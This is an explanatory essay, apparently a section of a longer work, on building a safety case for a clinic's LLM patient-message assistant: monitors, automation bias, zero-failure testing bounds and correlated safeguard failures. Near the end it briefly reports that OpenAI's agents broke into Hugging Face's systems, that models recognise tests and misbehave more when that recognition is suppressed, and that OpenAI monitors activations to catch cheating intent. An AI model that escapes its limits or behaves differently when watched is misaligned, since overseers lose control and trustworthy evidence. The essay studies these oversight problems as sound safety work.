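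Differences between groups occur in practice. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts the accuracy and confidence of language models on medical questions. Testoni and Calixto tested conformal prediction on three models with 70 billion weights, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 90.1% for a biomedical version of Llama, but the latter's coverage was only 86.2% on infectious diseases. That shortfall could be due to chance, since there were only about 145 questions per specialty.

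The third model, Llama 3.1, reached only 85.5% overall, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence, but a sound conformal procedure should compensate for overconfidence by keeping more answers. Their program built each set from 20 sampled answers, so the sampling may have broken the guarantee by excluding correct answers that the model never gave.

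### Counting the alarms

The probe from the triage experiment could serve as a separate alarm. About 6% of the real patient messages in that experiment were hazards, so 10,000 such messages would contain about 600 hazards and 9,400 harmless messages. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give 540 true alarms and 940 false ones, and miss 60 hazards. The table compares this monitor with some alternatives.

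| Emergencies in 10,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 90% | 540 | 940 | 60 | 36% |
| 600 | 90% | 98% | 540 | 188 | 60 | 74% |
| 600 | 98% | 90% | 588 | 940 | 12 | 38% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |

Test sets with many emergencies make a monitor look better than it will in use. Hazards made up 36% of the full set of 400 triage cases. At that rate, 84% of the first monitor's alarms would be true, compared with 36% in the inbox. On the 200 real messages, the original scoring program counted 21 flags in Qwen's own advice, and only three were for real hazards.

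At 450 threads a week, 10,000 messages would arrive in about 22 weeks, and nurses would see about 67 alarms a week. At a minute each, dismissing all 940 false alarms would take less than 16 hours over that period, so the clinic would have time for them. The greater danger is that a nurse will learn that two alarms in three are needless and only glance at Ruth's.

### Whether clinicians catch a model's errors

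Referral depends on the recipient judging the case independently, which automation bias can prevent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to, as a nurse with a full inbox does.

The randomised trial *Trust or Verify?* (2025) tested this with a language model. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group but not the other. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training had not fully protected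 them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when physicians accept bad advice. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered exam questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

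In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. This comparison was not randomised, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, it suggests that when drafts are based on retrieved documents, a wrong draft may be harder for a nurse to catch if it has a plausible citation. Apparent support from the sources was usually a good sign, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others.

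Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also reviews three trials of physicians working with language models. One found no significant benefit for diagnosis, and the other two found improvements in managing patients and in diagnosis. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the three trials. A clinic therefore can't assume that adding a nurse will correct the model's errors.

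Reviewers may catch errors more easily when they are specialists and the model rarely makes errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with a model that was not a language model. The model showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The rate in the dermatology study was higher, at 17 of 48, but it counts only physicians who had been right at first, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

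Researchers are also testing ways to reduce automation bias. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists a trial in which physicians learn ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can only be as reliable as the uncertainty score it is based on. A green signal beside a confident mistake might lead physicians to trust the mistake, as a plausible citation might.

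### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of field evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and alerts the clinician if it finds a problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool led one clinician to examine an infant's heart. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said she would otherwise have missed it.

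Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the model, developed the first large study of the tool. That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It mainly measured errors in care rather than patients' recovery.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without the decision support tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45%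 lower to 8% higher. These results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the tool.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival, so it gives little evidence about the cases that matter most for the escalation requirement.

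The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if these included all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, they also included at least 521 of the 805 decisions to follow it only partly or not at all. Ignoring good advice was therefore a much bigger problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice.

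If the clinic's nurses disregarded true alarms as often as these officers wholly disregarded red alerts, they would fail to act on about 125 of the 540. Adding the 60 emergencies the monitor missed gives about 185 of 600, or 31%. A nurse may well take an alarm about chest tightness more seriously than a busy clinician takes a comment on a treatment plan, but the clinic would have to measure this. It could occasionally place an old emergency in the queue, with or without an alarm, or plant an error in a draft, and count how often nurses respond correctly. Even if they caught 20 out of 20 planted cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

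## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

The 14% follows from a rule that applies to any test without a failure. If the assistant misses a share p of emergencies, the probability that it gets through n independent emergencies without a miss is

P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model handles n independent test emergencies without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of doing so. Unless n is small, this bound is about 3/n. Handling 300 emergencies without a failure therefore gives a bound of 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

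At the Veterans Affairs rate, this clinic would need about 700,000 threads, or 30 years of its inbox, to collect 30,000 emergencies. A single miss among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300. Rewording 1,500 real emergencies twenty times each wouldn't make up the shortfall, because the assistant will tend to get all the versions of a message right or all of them wrong. The resulting 30,000 tests might count for little more than 1,500, which gives a bound of 1 in 500.

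### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993) studied it for flight computers at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait to see a failure is more than 1.1 million years when testers run one copy, and 114 years when they run 10,000 copies at once.

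Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as developers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing takes less time for systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the same target would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers process many inputs a second, although the message assistant is closer to it. A computer could run 30,000 messages through the assistant overnight, but the clinic does not have 30,000 real emergencies with labels that nurses have checked.

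Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how confident a tester should be after a clean test. If the tester started with no opinion and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The clinic can count emergencies instead of hours. After handling 300 emergencies without a failure, the assistant has an even chance of handling the next 300 without one, and about a 1% chance of doing so for the next 30,000. A tester who claims more than this must already have been confident in the system before the test. In one of their examples, a tester runs a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours. To justify that claim, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

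### Whether inspection could close the gap

Such a belief could come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found the developer's record to be weak evidence. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, a tester with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next, which is 90% after eight successes. They considered mathematical proofs stronger evidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In their analysis, combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

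Inspection of a model's internals is a newer source of evidence, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates its value. Suppose the clinic thinks it equally likely that the assistant has a hidden flaw or doesn't. An assistant with the flaw misses 1 emergency in 1,000, and one without it misses 1 in 10,000. In a test on 300 emergencies, the chance of missing none is 74% with the flaw and 97% without it, so passing the test lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 43%. Now suppose that an inspection method finds the flaw in 80% of the models that have it and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 43% to 13%. To get the same result by testing alone, the clinic would need about 1,800 more emergencies without a miss, which would take nearly two years at its present rate.

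Inspection could therefore help most with rare flaws, which ordinary tests are worst at finding. But this depends on inspectors finding 80% of flaws. To measure that rate, researchers would have to plant flaws in many copies of a model and count how many the inspectors found, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Lindsey and colleagues, who thought a clean result from their own tracing methods should change a person's mind very little, presumably assumed a much lower rate. At 20%, inspection would be worth only about 250 emergencies. A clinic that assumed 80% without measuring it would risk the false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding that Barez and colleagues count among the risks of interpretability research.

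For now, inspection is more useful for deciding what to test, such as emergencies that patients blame on a cold. Testing the model on 300 of those cases without a failure gives much better evidence about how it will handle Ruth's message than testing it without a failure on 300 patients who write "crushing chest pain".

### Safeguards that fail together

The clinic can also lower its miss rate by adding a second safeguard. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of emergencies and a monitor catches 80% of those, so 2% of all emergencies are still missed. If the monitor tends to fail on the same cases as the assistant, and catches only 40% of the emergencies the assistant misses, 6% are still missed. With roughly 1,000 emergencies a year, the clinic would miss about 60 patients instead of 20.

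The clinic could easily overlook the difference, because the monitor may catch 80% of all emergencies in both cases.

| In 1,000 emergencies | Independent failures | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the message | 720 | 760 |
| Only the assistant flags it | 180 | 140 |
| Only the monitor flags it | 80 | 40 |
| Neither flags it | 20 | 60 |

Butler and Finelli separate the joint failure rate into a part that independence would predict and a remainder:

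P(both miss) = P(A) × P(M) + D

Here P(A) is the assistant's miss rate, P(M) is the monitor's, and D measures the dependence between their failures. D is zero when the failures are independent and 0.06 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.04 when the assistant and monitor share blind spots. Dividing 0.04 by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.4, gives a correlation of 0.33.

To measure D, the clinic must run both systems on the same labelled emergencies and count the ones that both miss. Separate test reports from two suppliers can't provide this count. The count will be small. In 300 emergencies the assistant would miss about 30, and if the monitor caught 12 of them, its true catch rate on such cases could be from 23% to 59%. The share of emergencies that both miss would then be between 4% and 8%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the assistant's own miss rate.

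It is risky to assume independence instead. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Seeing no joint failures in testing is also weak evidence of independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million, testers would probably see no joint failure in a century. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

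Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs with nothing in common fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose the assistant and the monitor each miss 2.5% of plain emergencies, which make up 80% of the total, and 40% of the remaining emergencies, which are like Ruth's. Each then misses 10% overall. If their failures were independent overall, both would miss the same 1% of emergencies. Even though they fail independently within each group, both miss the same 3.25%.

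A second safeguard is still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately developed versions bring some gain in reliability over a single version. The clinic would probably gain more from a monitor that works differently from the assistant. A probe on the assistant's activations can't detect what the assistant failed to compute, whereas a list of rules written by nurses might fail on different messages than the assistant does.

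The nurses are a safeguard too, but the assistant influences them. A nurse may read a message less carefully when the assistant hasn't flagged it, which makes her more likely to miss what the assistant missed, even when the message is easy. The clinic should therefore test nurses on messages the assistant has already sorted, because a test on an unsorted inbox could make them look more reliable than they will be.

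### A safety case for the message assistant

Such evidence can be combined in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. In sketches from 2024, Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety "probably infeasible" but hoped that a safety case could bound the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

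*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) lists three forms that the central argument can take. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing the harm, that outside controls prevent the harm, or that people can trust the system not to cause it. The message assistant can write a wrong dose or overlook an emergency, so the clinic can't argue that it is incapable of harm. The clinic also has too little evidence to argue that people can trust the assistant, so most of the short case below depends on outside controls.

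The main claim would be that patients who write to this clinic are at no greater risk with the current version of the assistant than they were without it, provided that a nurse edits every draft. To support this comparison, the clinic must measure how often its nurses overlook emergencies or respond to them late before it switches on the assistant.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Method that supplies it |
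|---|---|---|
| The assistant and monitor together miss under 4% of emergencies | At most 6 joint misses in 300 emergencies from shadow deployment | Testing, with a probe or rules as the monitor |
| A nurse opens every message within an hour | Times recorded by the inbox software | Staffing |
| Nurses act on flags | Responses to planted emergencies | Referral to a person |
| No draft states a dose that differs from the prescription | Code review, and tests with digits, words and tablet counts | Fixed protocol and filter |
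| Drafts rarely offer a diagnosis | Clinicians' review of drafts, including replies to patients who press for one | Instructions or fine-tuning, and a filter |
| The test emergencies resemble future ones | Comparison with recent messages, and a search for signals such as the word "pain" | Inspection |
| Nobody uses a changed version before it passes these tests | Version records and the supplier's contract | Change control |

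The dose claim has the best support because it depends mainly on code that an engineer can read, and the escalation claim has the weakest. Shadow deployment would take about four months to collect 300 emergencies, and with six joint misses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would still be nearly 4%, or 40 patients a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow evaluation gives reliable enough evidence, so the clinic can't yet know whether a regulator would accept these results.

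The case is tolerable only because a nurse opens every message within an hour, which limits how long those 40 patients wait. A critic should therefore challenge that claim first, including whether it holds on weekends. If the clinic can't staff the inbox then, it could switch the assistant off outside working hours and tell patients where to call.

Inspection supports only one of the seven claims, though the monitor may also use it. The safety argument doesn't rely on steering or model editing, because instructions and a current dose table achieve the same result for this product.

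### Three published proposals

The NHS standards already require a safety case, and Gigiu proposes adding explanations of the model's behaviour to it at five stages: identifying hazards, validation, clinical evaluation, controlling risks, and monitoring after release. In a simulated example, a model predicts sepsis from vital signs and blood tests. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, shows that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard, retrain the model, and add new explanations to the safety case.

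This is a sensible use of inspection because the explanation leads to a specific hazard and repair. However, a sepsis model has a few named inputs, while the message assistant receives free text. For language models, Gigiu suggests displays of attention and summaries of the model's written reasoning, but written reasoning can omit whatever decided the answer. The paper treats such evidence as "corroborative rather than conclusive", which is about right, but also calls it "core" to the safety case. The clinic should treat explanations as corroborative, and use them to add entries to the hazard log but never to remove any.

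Williams and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that developers argue for "alignment plausibility", by analogy with the biological plausibility that regulators look for in new health products. In their example, the developer of a fictional therapy product called TheraGPT would claim to have written down values from clinical practice, that training has given the product those values, and that supervision will detect any drift. These claims apply to the whole product rather than to the underlying model. Williams and colleagues prescribe no metrics and leave the developer to choose them, although regulators could set minimum expectations.

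The proposal addresses harms that testing individual messages can't detect. A patient who talks to a chatbot every night may become dependent on it even if no single reply would trouble a reviewer. A filter isn't enough to prevent such harms, so Williams and colleagues argue for trust in the model. They acknowledge that the methods for measuring alignment are less developed than the physiology behind biological plausibility, and hope that an explicit standard would push developers to build better ones.

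London's objection to relying on theories of mechanism in medicine applies to this analogy too, because a developer could support all three claims with good procedures and still have a product that misses emergencies. Williams and colleagues also ask for evidence of behaviour before and after release, and for a message assistant, that evidence should matter most. The clinic would struggle to support the claim about training because the supplier did most of the training.

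The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

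By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But the hazards it addresses are mostly those of a capable agent that escapes its limits or does damage with its tools. The clinic can't adopt such a case as its own, because an agent that stays in its sandbox may still wrongly file Ruth's message under refills. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves the same gap because its definition of "developer" excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. Whoever sells the message assistant has to write the missing part of the argument.

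### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use evidence from activations when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025, contains an early example. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. The researchers suppressed internal features linked to this recognition and repeated some of the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Anthropic used this internal evidence to check how far it could rely on its behavioural tests, and included both sets of results in the card when it released the model.

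OpenAI uses activations to monitor models during training and internal use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the activations at every token the model generates. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

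In this system, an activation reading prompts an investigation, but reviewers use other evidence to reach a conclusion. OpenAI also relied on other evidence for a larger decision in August 2026, when it kept its biggest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations of behaviour and safeguards. Before release, the company also evaluates monitorability, including whether a model that intends to cheat reveals this in its written reasoning. Its reviewers then judge whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. A clinic could give a probe the same limited role by using high scores to send messages to a nurse, while still requiring someone to read messages with low scores.

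### When something changes

A safety case describes one version of a product. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount, and that testers can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without failure. A supplier's new model is a much bigger change than a repair. How much evidence the clinic loses depends on what changed.

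| Change | What remains valid | What the clinic must redo |
|---|---|---|
| New dose table | Escalation and scope results, if the table affects only the dose code | Dose tests on complete drafts |
| New instructions | Code that writes the dose | Escalation and scope tests |
| New fine-tuning | The same code | All tests of drafts and flags, and any probe or threshold |
| New model from the supplier | The same code, and the labelled messages | All of the above, and the count of joint misses |
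| New group of patients | The same code | Escalation tests and thresholds, on the new patients' messages |

In the United States, a manufacturer can plan for some changes to a product in a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests for each, and the results the product must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. FDA practice on generative models may also develop through individual products before the agency issues guidance.

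A plan works well for changes the manufacturer controls, such as new instructions or a recalibrated threshold. A supplier's next model is harder to include, because nobody outside the supplier can describe the change in advance. The manufacturer could instead specify the tests any replacement must pass. It should run the old and new models on the same emergencies and compare them case by case. Two models that each miss six in 300 may miss entirely different ones, in which case nurses who have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes would be watching for the wrong messages.

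Repeated testing also gives bad models more chances to pass. A model that misses 1% of emergencies has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. If the supplier sends twenty such models over the years, and the clinic tests each on new emergencies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The clinic needs fresh emergencies for each test, even though reusing old ones would save work, because people who keep adjusting the product until it passes will gradually fit it to the messages they reuse. Shadow deployment can provide fresh emergencies while the old version stays in use.

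### Without access to the weights

Most manufacturers of such products will probably rent a foundation model. Covington reports that under the FDA's discussion paper, the manufacturer still has to evaluate the finished device. The FDA also asks which contracts and technical controls would let a manufacturer detect and respond to a supplier's update. A contract could oblige the supplier to keep a named version running and to give several months' notice before retiring it. The manufacturer could also send the same few hundred messages every night and compare the replies. Because hardware alone can shift token probabilities, the manufacturer would have to look for changes larger than the usual variation. This check could still miss an update that affected only rare messages.

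The supplier could voluntarily file a description of its model with the FDA, in what the agency calls a master file, and let manufacturers refer to it in their own submissions. This protects trade secrets, but the regulator might then know more about the model than the company responsible for the device, which could cite the file in its safety case without being able to check it. A description of architecture and training data would also reveal little about how the assistant responds when a patient mentions a tight chest in a refill request.

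A manufacturer with only black-box access would have to ask the supplier to train probes or trace missed emergencies using the manufacturer's labelled messages, and to report the results. Patients' privacy would complicate this, and the supplier would be checking its own product. Regulators could give suppliers a reason to agree. According to Williams and colleagues, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration holds that a general-purpose AI system may count as a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. The developer must then either prevent that use or show that it is safe.

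Without such help, the manufacturer can still test behaviour, write doses in code, filter drafts and add its own monitor. Its safety case would lose the inspection evidence that its test emergencies resemble future ones, so the manufacturer would have to compensate by testing on more real messages. It would also need a plan for when the supplier withdraws the tested version before the new one has passed, because the only safe replacement then may be a nurse who reads the inbox unaided.
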